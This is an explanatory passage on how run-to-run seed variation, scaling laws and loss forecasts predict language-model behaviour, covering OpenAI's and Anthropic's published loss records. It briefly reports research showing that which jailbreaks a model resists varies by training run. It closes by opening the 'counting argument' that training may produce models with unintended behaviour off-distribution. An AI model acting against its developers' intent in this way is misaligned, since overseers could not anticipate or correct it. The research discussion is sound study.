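| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 85.1% | 0.24 | 94.8% | 82.4% |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 68.4% | 2.83 | 79.1% | 58.0% |
| COPA: which is the likelier cause or effect? | 73.2% | 12.83 | 67.6% | 57.0% |

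On BoolQ, the score varied by about a quarter of a point between runs, but two runs gave different answers to 5.2 per cent of the questions. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed on about 25 per cent, so most mistakes were common to both runs. On COPA, by contrast, the total score was also unreliable. Larger training sets tended to go with more consistent answers, but the relationship was weak. Five seeds are too few to say much about how often a run fails badly.

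Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found similar effects in a much larger model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, they fine-tuned a Qwen model from Alibaba, with 36 billion parameters of which 4 billion are active, to reason in Greek. They spent weeks building new training datasets to try to raise its score before they tried changing only the seed. Three seeds gave scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider range than any of their deliberate changes produced. They calculated that reliably detecting even their largest measured effect would take about 11 runs of each version.

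The two runs with nearly equal scores still behaved differently. One failed to give its answer in the requested format 10 per cent of the time, and the other 3 per cent. The low-scoring run failed 41 per cent of the time. But all three almost always reasoned in Greek. The recipe reliably produced this behaviour, which nearly every training example demonstrated, while some other behaviours varied with the seed.

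### Whether larger models converge

This problem should arguably shrink with scale. Only one set of probabilities minimises the loss on a given source of text, so models that approach the minimum must also approach one another. Larger models reconverged faster in Fehlauer and colleagues' study, which fits this argument, but the study stopped at 410 million parameters. The argument also applies only to text like the training data, since two models could match perfectly on such text and still differ on other inputs.

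Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, have since measured how quickly the convergence happens. They measured disagreement as the improvement from pooling models' predictions, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In four sets of public models that differed only in seed, disagreement shrank in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.138 and 0.200. A tenfold increase in size therefore reduces disagreement by 27 to 37 per cent, and halving it takes between 32 and about 150 times as many parameters.

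At that rate, the runs converge slowly. The rest of the avoidable error shrank faster, so disagreement between runs made up a growing share of what remained. Disagreement was also greater on specialised text, such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs, and it shrank more slowly for tokens that were hard to predict. An average over ordinary text therefore tends to understate how much models differ on difficult or unusual material.

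Some apparent convergence between models comes from shared training. D'Amour and colleagues also found that two copies of a larger image network disagreed on only 25.3 per cent of ObjectNet images, half the figure for ResNet-50, but these copies came from a single pretraining run and differed only in their fine-tuning. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that language models differ less the more training they share before separating, so fine-tuned copies of one model are likely to differ less than models pretrained separately.

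For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten language models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. The models started from different parameters but saw the data in the same order. They appear to be the largest language models that researchers have pretrained from scratch several times, changing only the seed. Averaged over training, the standard deviation of their scores was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, and 1.11 points on a set of 164 programming problems. The paper reports total scores, which do not show how often the models agreed on individual questions. A standard deviation of 0.21 points is about what one would expect if one model was right and another wrong on 9 per cent of HellaSwag's 10,042 questions, with chance determining which model was right on each.

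In smaller models, even total scores have sometimes varied between seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters using eight seeds. Accuracy on many tests varied greatly, even with the data order fixed, but HellaSwag scores and the loss on Wikipedia text were fairly stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three seeds at 3 billion parameters. Scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points, and the training method under study appeared to lower the score with one seed and raise it with another. On each of the other main groups of tests, the method's effect had the same direction with all three seeds.

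Safety behaviour can also depend on the seed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs. Their paper, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, reports that the prompts a model refused depended more on the individual run than on its pretraining data.

Training runs with different seeds could converge on the same bad behaviour. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared different models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters rather than different seeds, warns that models may become alike by sharing the same failures. Comparing seeds would not reveal failures that all the runs shared.

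No one appears to have published a comparison of seeds at the scale of the leading models. By the six-operations rule, each of Madaan and colleagues' runs took about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/280 of the compute for Marin 535B-A23B, which used far less than the largest known runs. If disagreement keeps shrinking at the rate Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured, two frontier models trained from the same recipe would agree more often than these smaller models but still differ on some answers.

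## How well the loss can be predicted

Two training runs that differ only in their seed can produce models that answer many questions differently but have nearly the same loss. Developers can therefore use small runs to study how the loss depends on network size and the amount of text, then forecast the loss of a large run before paying for it.

### The formula and its constants

The usual formula for the final loss is

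L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five numbers by fitting the formula to finished runs. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable, and many different words could follow "she opened the". The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from seeing only D tokens.

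These two terms are power laws, so each tenfold increase in N or D divides the corresponding term by a fixed factor. If α is 0.34, the factor for N is 10^0.34, or about 2.2. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that a power law appears as a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to extend beyond the data.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) established the pattern at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted the formula above. They got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. These are known as the Chinchilla constants, after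 the model the team built to test its conclusions. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives:

406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 = 0.083

410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 0.163

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens. Its parameter term is 0.052 and its data term is 0.251, so its predicted loss is 1.99. The two models needed similar amounts of compute by the six-operations rule, 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher. Gopher had too many parameters for its data, and the smaller Chinchilla outperformed it on most tests.

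This contradicted the advice in the 2020 paper. For ten times as much compute, Kaplan's team recommended a network about 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team had left out the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, which holds a large share of the parameters in small networks.

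The Chinchilla constants also needed correcting. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the results of the runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper and refitted the formula. The published constants matched those results poorly, and margins of error as narrow as the stated ones would have required more than 600,000 runs.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) |
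|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.3658 |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The two sets of constants look very different, but the losses they predict for Chinchilla differ by only 2 per cent, because a larger B and a larger β nearly cancel at that scale. Their values of E differ much more. The gap of 0.13 is larger than the whole penalty for Chinchilla's limited number of parameters, so the formula's estimate of the lowest possible loss is not very reliable.

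### Why the average is steady

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If one run gives "chocolate" a probability of 5 per cent and another gives it 2 per cent, their losses on that word are 3.0 and 3.9.

If gaps of about that size went in random directions, the two averages over ten million tokens would differ by only about 0.0003. In practice the gaps cancel less completely, because a model that misidentifies a document's subject will do worse on many of the document's tokens. But even if all the gaps within each 1,000-token document went the same way, the averages would typically differ by only about 0.01.

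This explains why repeated runs agree, but not why the loss falls so smoothly as networks grow. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed one answer in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. In their model, a network learns many separate skills, starting with the most useful, and the skill ranked k-th matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^−(1+α). Once a network has learned the first n skills, the skills it lacks add a total loss roughly proportional to n^−α. This total follows a power law even if the network acquires each skill suddenly. Other explanations also produce power laws, so the good fit of the curve does not show that this one is right.

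### Forecasts that Marin registered in advance

A formula that fits finished runs may fail to predict the next one, so the best test is a forecast published before the run. Marin published such a forecast for Delphi, a suite of dense language models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. At each of several compute budgets, the team trained networks of different sizes and gave the smaller ones more tokens, so that every run used the same amount of compute. The best size at each budget is intermediate, because a network that is too small can't make good use of the data and one that is too large is trained on too little of it. The team fitted its formula to the smaller models and used it to predict the loss of the larger ones.

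The largest Delphi run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. A forecast made with 300 times less compute than the run came within 0.2 per cent of its final loss.

Delphi's forecast was very good, because its error of 0.2 per cent was about a hundredth of the improvement it had to predict. By the Chinchilla formula, a 300-fold increase in compute to 10^23 FLOP lowers the best achievable loss from about 2.45 to about 2.0, so a forecast of no improvement would have been 22 per cent too high.

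Marin's next large forecast was for a mixture of experts with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Hall reports that this run finished within 1 per cent of its registered loss. A 1 per cent difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Near 10^23 FLOP, the Chinchilla formula implies that lowering the loss by 1 per cent takes about 50 per cent more compute, whereas lowering it by 0.2 per cent takes about 9 per cent more.

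For the 535-billion-parameter run, the team again registered a forecast before training. In early September, about two weeks into training, Hall wrote that the run was "lining up with our predictions". This early match is weaker evidence than the two finished forecasts. According to Dial, the team later changed the data mixture twice and lengthened the training passages twice. Each change alters what the network has to predict, so the loss can move for reasons unrelated to how well the network is learning.

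### Faults that the forecasts could have missed

A scaling law fitted to stable runs predicts the loss of other stable runs, but it can't predict whether a larger run will become unstable. Hall recalls that the team started training an earlier model, Marin 32B, without carefully tuning its settings, and that its loss kept spiking until they changed the attention layers.

Before the 535-billion-parameter run, Dial looked for such problems by using the new hardware as much as possible for a month and inspecting many graphs by hand. The gradient spikes that appeared when he multiplied one learning rate by 1.2 came from the embedding, to which the team had applied Hyperball, an optimiser method that holds the overall size of a block of parameters constant. The spikes grew as training went on and disappeared when the team stopped applying Hyperball to the embedding. If Dial had tested only the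 planned setting, he would have had no reason to change it.

He found two other faults in the same period. In about one run in ten, a calculation spread across several chips went wrong roughly once every 10,000 steps and made the parameters of the output layer collapse. In a run of 390,000 steps with this fault, the error would have occurred about 39 times. The other fault appeared only in networks trained on far more data than the most compute-efficient amount. Without a small penalty on large output values, those values kept growing until the loss diverged. Marin's final run was well into that range, with about 780 tokens per active parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

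### A new recipe needs a new law

The constants in a scaling law apply to one training recipe. Delphi's recipe changes some settings as the runs grow. One of its rules multiplies the learning rate by (2.5 billion / D)^0.3, which is about 0.19 for the 600-billion-token run. The law holds for networks trained according to such rules, so a developer who kept the small runs' learning rate for a larger run would have no reason to expect the loss the law predicts.

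When the Marin team moved from Delphi's dense networks to a mixture of experts, the new recipe needed 6.7 times fewer operations in theory. By the Chinchilla formula, an improvement of that size lowers the loss by about 4 per cent near 10^23 FLOP. A forecast from the old law would therefore have been off by several times the team's actual error. The training text also affects the loss. Dial warns against comparing the losses of Marin's two earlier mixture-of-experts runs because one trained on more code, which is easier to predict than ordinary text.

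In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much recipes changed over a longer period. They took published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained small networks with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They could not compare losses across different training texts, so they scored the networks on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more so. The two kinds of improvement hardly interacted, which suggests a combined gain of about 44 times. Anyone using a law from 2019 to estimate the compute needed for a small 2025 model would have overestimated it by roughly that factor.

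The gain for large models may be quite different. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less when a network has plenty of capacity, and that the main benefit of better designs was to make very large runs possible.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models on a fixed sample of its private code. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an OpenAI talk, explains that OpenAI uses this code because it is not public, so the models cannot have memorised it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that laboratories should use this loss, which he calls log-perplexity, to compare models and set shared safety standards.

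overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the first two losses below, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the rest. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
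| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Two days later, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It left out the unreleased model and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR has since given a range of roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

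If the recipe stayed fixed and compute grew fivefold every year, the Chinchilla exponents imply that the gap between the loss and E would shrink by about 22 per cent a year, so each year's fall would be smaller than the last. A sevenfold acceleration therefore means that OpenAI changed its recipe, increased its compute much faster than before, or both. Raschka notes that the published chart does not show training compute, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

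### Competing explanations of the acceleration

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research continued. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated, and then used its spare compute for several larger runs in quick succession. He treats this as the default explanation unless another explains the events better, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

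If he is right, neither of METR's two slopes is a good guide to the future, because the first covers a period when pretraining had stalled and the second covers the recovery. The average slope from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026 is about 0.057 a year.

Alternatively, the measurements may exaggerate the bend. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. The blog's author doubts that the small sample explains the curve, because all the models are tested on the same code. An unlucky sample would affect them in similar ways and would not easily produce a sharp turn in 2026.

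OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not have been adjusted for this. If the new tokens were 10 per cent longer on average, a model that predicted the code as well as before would have a loss about 10 per cent higher, because each token would contain more to predict. The almost flat line from GPT-4 to GPT-4o could then hide real progress. Correcting for this would make the early trend steeper and the acceleration smaller, but would not change the fall during 2026.

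Broader measures of ability don't clearly support the bend either. Techkoll reports that two indexes that combine many tests, one from METR and one from Epoch AI, show no bend at that time. In a note of 5 December, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that this may be because models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as many steps of written reasoning. Improving at this can raise test results while the base model's loss hardly changes, so there could be a real bend in the loss even though the indexes show none.

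### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, is now chief science officer at Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss record in reply to OpenAI's. 机器之心 lists these values:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
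| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, and the lower numbers do not mean that Anthropic's models predict text better. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's account of a company recovering from its own delays.

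From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, it fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. Part of that difference may arise because the last model is unreleased. Unreleased models are usually ahead of released ones, so including one only at the end of a curve makes the recent fall look steeper.

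Anthropic's disclosures also suggest that changes to the training recipe now matter more than growth in compute. Sam McCandlish, another leader of the 2020 study and now Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and often much less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. A law based only on parameters and tokens cannot predict when researchers will find such improvements.

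Long-range forecasts of the loss therefore depend heavily on which past trend one extends. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities as the loss on OpenAI's code falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761. From there, OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 around April 2027 if the loss kept falling at its 2026 rate, around the end of 2027 at the four-year average rate, and in the second half of 2029 at the rate before 2026.

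## How well abilities can be predicted

Even an exact forecast of the loss is not enough to predict what a model will be able to do, because the loss is an average over every kind of text and a particular ability may affect very few tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that guesses these digits has a loss of 2.30 on each of them, and a model that gives the right digit a probability of 99 per cent has a loss of 0.01. Learning to add therefore lowers the average loss by 2.29 / 10,000, or about 0.0002. Delphi's loss forecast was unusually accurate, but its error was 0.2 per cent of a loss of about 2, or about 0.004, which is some seventeen times larger than the change from learning to add.

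Two models with the same average loss can also have different losses on individual tokens. A model has an average loss of 1 if it gives every correct token a probability of 37 per cent, but also if it gives half of them a probability of 100 per cent and the other half 13.5 per cent. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such differences could reflect different abilities.

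### Emergent abilities and harsh metrics

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it from the small models' scores. Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that such abilities exist. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) summarises this view as the claim that performance improves abruptly once a model is large enough to learn a particular concept. If so, a developer could not forecast the ability from small training runs, because they would all score at or near the level of guessing.

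Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. A metric that gives no credit for a partly correct answer can turn steady improvement into a sudden leap. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole ten-digit answer right with probability p^10:

| Accuracy per digit | Ten-digit answers fully correct |
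|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves from 50 to 70 per cent accuracy per digit has learned a good deal, but its score for whole answers hardly rises. On a test of 100 sums, the model at 50 per cent would have a 91 per cent chance of getting none right, so it would probably score the same as a model with no ability.

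Whole answers often matter most, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. But accuracy per digit can help forecast when whole answers will become reliable. Anyone who had found a steady trend in that measure in small models could have roughly predicted the point. This works only if the finer measure improves smoothly, which it doesn't always do. According to Zhao and colleagues, Schaeffer's team found that about 8 per cent of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, remained emergent.

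Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder still to predict, because they also depend on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 30 per cent and the others 28, 22 and 20. It answers correctly because the right option has the highest probability. A larger model gives the right option 40 per cent but one of the wrong options 45. Its loss on the right answer is lower, at 0.92 compared with 1.20, but it gets the question wrong.

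### Runs that fall into two clusters

Zhao and colleagues proposed another source of jumps. Most published scaling curves use a single run at each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from the luck of the seed. The team trained many copies of each model, differing only in the seed, on four tasks:

| Task | Models | Seeds per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers longer than any in training (length 40, after training on up to 35) | 1 to 12 layers, or 1 to 12 attention heads per layer | 200 |
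| Counting over longer sequences than in training (60, after training on up to 30) | 1 to 8 layers, or 1 to 16 heads per layer | 250 |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | 80 (20 for some tests of the larger model) |
| Turning English statements into questions | 3 to 6 layers | 80 |

At many sizes, the addition models split into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually. The most common score jumped at the size where successful runs began to outnumber failed ones.

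Training only one model at each size can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump or even a decline. Suppose failed runs score 0 and successful ones 90, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. The average score rises steadily, from 18 to 36, 54 and 72. But a researcher who trains one model at each size has a 54 per cent chance of seeing a single jump from 0 to 90, and a 39 per cent chance of seeing a larger model score worse than a smaller one. From their counting runs, Zhao and colleagues could pick one seed whose curve jumped and another whose curve rose almost in a straight line.

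The runs still formed two clusters when the team replaced the all-or-nothing score for addition with a continuous one, based on the worst-predicted token in each answer. All-or-nothing scoring alone therefore did not produce the clusters, which is evidence against the view that a better metric will always smooth out a jump.

Pretraining a language model 80 times was too expensive, so for MMLU the researchers took pretrained Qwen models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them again on a mixture of news and exam questions. With 5 per cent exam questions, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format. With 10 per cent, one group of copies stayed near zero and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options. With more than 20 per cent, every copy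 scored around that level or higher. The larger model did so consistently with 10 per cent. The loss on exam answers also fell into clusters, but the distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak and did not show the split.

There was also a real threshold, at a different model size from the one a single curve would suggest. No addition model generalised to longer sums until it had three layers, or two heads per layer. At that size, a group of successful runs appeared abruptly, although most runs failed until the models were larger. In the counting task, models with one layer, however wide they were, failed at the longer sequences despite near-perfect scores on the lengths they had trained on.

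The grammar task shows that larger models can each become more consistent without becoming more like one another. To turn "the dog that can't swim can run" into a question, a speaker of English moves the main verb's "can" to the front. A model might instead learn to move the first auxiliary. All the questions in the training data fitted both rules. In one setting, three-layer models scored around 70 per cent on sentences where the rules differ, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent and some scored 0, because each had learned one of the rules, depending on the seed.

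These experiments used small models, and the MMLU runs only imitated independent pretraining. The ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues pretrained had HellaSwag scores too close together to form separate clusters. This is consistent with clusters appearing mainly near the size at which a model can first learn an ability.

### How often scores follow the loss

A downstream scaling law predicts the score on a particular task, usually from the loss. One common form is

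y = a × e^(cx) + b

where y is the score, x is the loss on some chosen text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to smaller models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this works by re-examining an earlier study of 46 tasks. Only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, followed the formula closely. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

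To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure their losses on a common sample, and the choice of sample, though largely arbitrary, can change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models appeared much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the sample reversed which training collection looked better.

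Test setup also mattered. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. The second study found no trend on BoolQ because its models' losses were too close together. The first covered a wider range of losses and found a clearer trend.

The BoolQ case is a reason not to treat 39 per cent as a permanent limit on how many abilities can be predicted. Some of the failures reflect noisy tests or too narrow a range of models, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may overcome them. The figure also comes from one set of models and tasks. But a developer can't assume that performance on a new task will follow a smooth curve just because the loss does.

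### Forecasts that have worked

The Marin team forecast Delphi's benchmark scores as well as its loss. To forecast a score, they first predicted a loss from compute, then converted that loss into a score. For a test with four options, the conversion might use an S-shaped curve that starts at 25 per cent and approaches 100.

The second step can magnify errors in the first. Suppose most of the rise in the score happens while the loss falls from 2.1 to 1.9. In the middle of the rise, an error of 0.2 per cent in the forecast loss would shift the predicted score by about 2 points, and an error of 1 per cent would shift it by about 11. If all the small models still score no better than chance, their scores don't show where the rise will begin. Forecasters can reduce this problem by using the loss on the test's correct answers, which may improve well before the score does.

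In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, without using the loss. They collected results for about 7,000 models, most of them post-trained by many groups. For each test, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98 per cent of the models should fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, the curves give 83 per cent on IFEval (a test of following explicit instructions), 54 per cent on the hardest section of a mathematics test, and 42 per cent on GPQA (a set of difficult science questions).

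They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. In mathematics, later models kept scoring above the old curve, which suggests that better methods were raising scores beyond what compute alone would explain.

This is useful for planning, but easier than forecasting a record-breaking run. The later periods were only three months long, and the check covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used. The S-shaped curve also predicts the best result of many attempts, so a single run could fall well short. Its average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a curve that ignored compute.

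Hu and colleagues trained a neural network with 19.5 million parameters to forecast how well models will score on tasks. The training data came from 144 past runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network predicts later scores from those in the first 20 per cent of training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curve the true future loss rather than a forecast.

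Individual token probabilities improved the forecasts more than their average did. The full network beat a version that saw only past scores on all ten of the main groups of tests, while adding average probabilities to the past scores made the forecasts worse on eight of the ten. The method also worked on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, and on a model with a different design. In 76.6 per cent of cases, it correctly predicted which of two training set-ups would finish with the higher score, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. But a developer can use the method only after completing the first fifth of the training run.

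Loss appears to predict ability much better when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, settings, design or tokeniser. This fits the earlier results, since many of the confusing comparisons involved different training text.

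Such a correspondence between loss and abilities lets a developer use the loss to choose between two designs without knowing what either will be able to do. The developer can't use it to predict which abilities will appear at a loss that no model has yet reached. It can also fail for individual abilities. In the MMLU experiment, every seed used the same training data and the training loss varied smoothly, but only some copies could answer in the right format.

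### What post-training adds

Another difficulty with all these uses of the loss is that developers measure it before most post-training. The clearest example is Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, in which Kaplan compared both companies' losses with their models' scores on a general index of ability.

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built because individual benchmarks usually become too easy within one to three years. It combines many tests using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a simple form of the method, a model of ability C has an expected score of

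1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

on a test of difficulty d, where s measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting this to many models and tests at once places them all on a single scale, even if no model has taken every test. The units are arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean twice the ability of 75. *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on an Anthropic model report, explains that Anthropic added hundreds of mostly private tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

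机器之心 gives these values from Kaplan's article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

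GPT-4o and o3 differ in loss by 0.002, or about 0.2 per cent, which is no more than the error in Delphi's forecast. But they differ in ability by 22 points, which is more than the 16.4-point gap between Fable 5 and Anthropic's unreleased model. Someone who knew only the losses would have expected the two models to be about equally capable.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. OpenAI used it to train o1 and o3 to write out long reasoning before they answer, so their higher scores also depend on more computation per question. The table does not separate the effect of the training from that of the extra computation.

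Loss still helps predict ability when post-training is similar. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both answer without lengthy reasoning, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scored 10 points higher. Large falls in the Claude models' loss during 2026 also coincided with large gains in ability, although their post-training changed over the same period.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss tends to set a lower limit on its abilities but no upper limit. A low loss is evidence that the base model is capable, and post-training may then add a great deal. A high loss is weaker evidence that the model is not capable. For example, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, yet its loss on ordinary text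 would be infinite if it gave tokens containing that letter a probability of zero.

Kaplan was arguing against OpenAI's proposal to base limits on training on the loss, and the ability scores come from an index made by his own company, Anthropic. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. This makes comparisons between the companies less reliable, but it does not explain a gap between two OpenAI models. Pachocki's article lists progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of the measure.

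How much post-training adds depends on the ability. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that base models already came close to the best post-trained scores on tests of knowledge, but fell well short in mathematics and in following instructions. A forecast based on pretraining should therefore be more useful for predicting a model's knowledge than its problem-solving ability.

Larsen and colleagues are unsure how much future post-training progress will depend on better base models. They find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. If so, one of the most consequential abilities could arrive without any further fall in pretraining loss.

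## Whether a vast space of outcomes makes unintended behaviour likely

Knowing what a model will be able to do is not enough to predict what it will choose to do. Some researchers argue that countless solutions fit the training data but few of them behave as intended in every other situation, so training will probably produce one that does not.

### The counting argument

In full, the argument runs:

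1. Many different solutions fit the training data about equally well.
2. Most of these solutions act otherwise than the developer intended on off-distribution inputs.
3. Training picks among them roughly according to how many there are of each kind.
4. Training will therefore probably return a solution with unintended behaviour.

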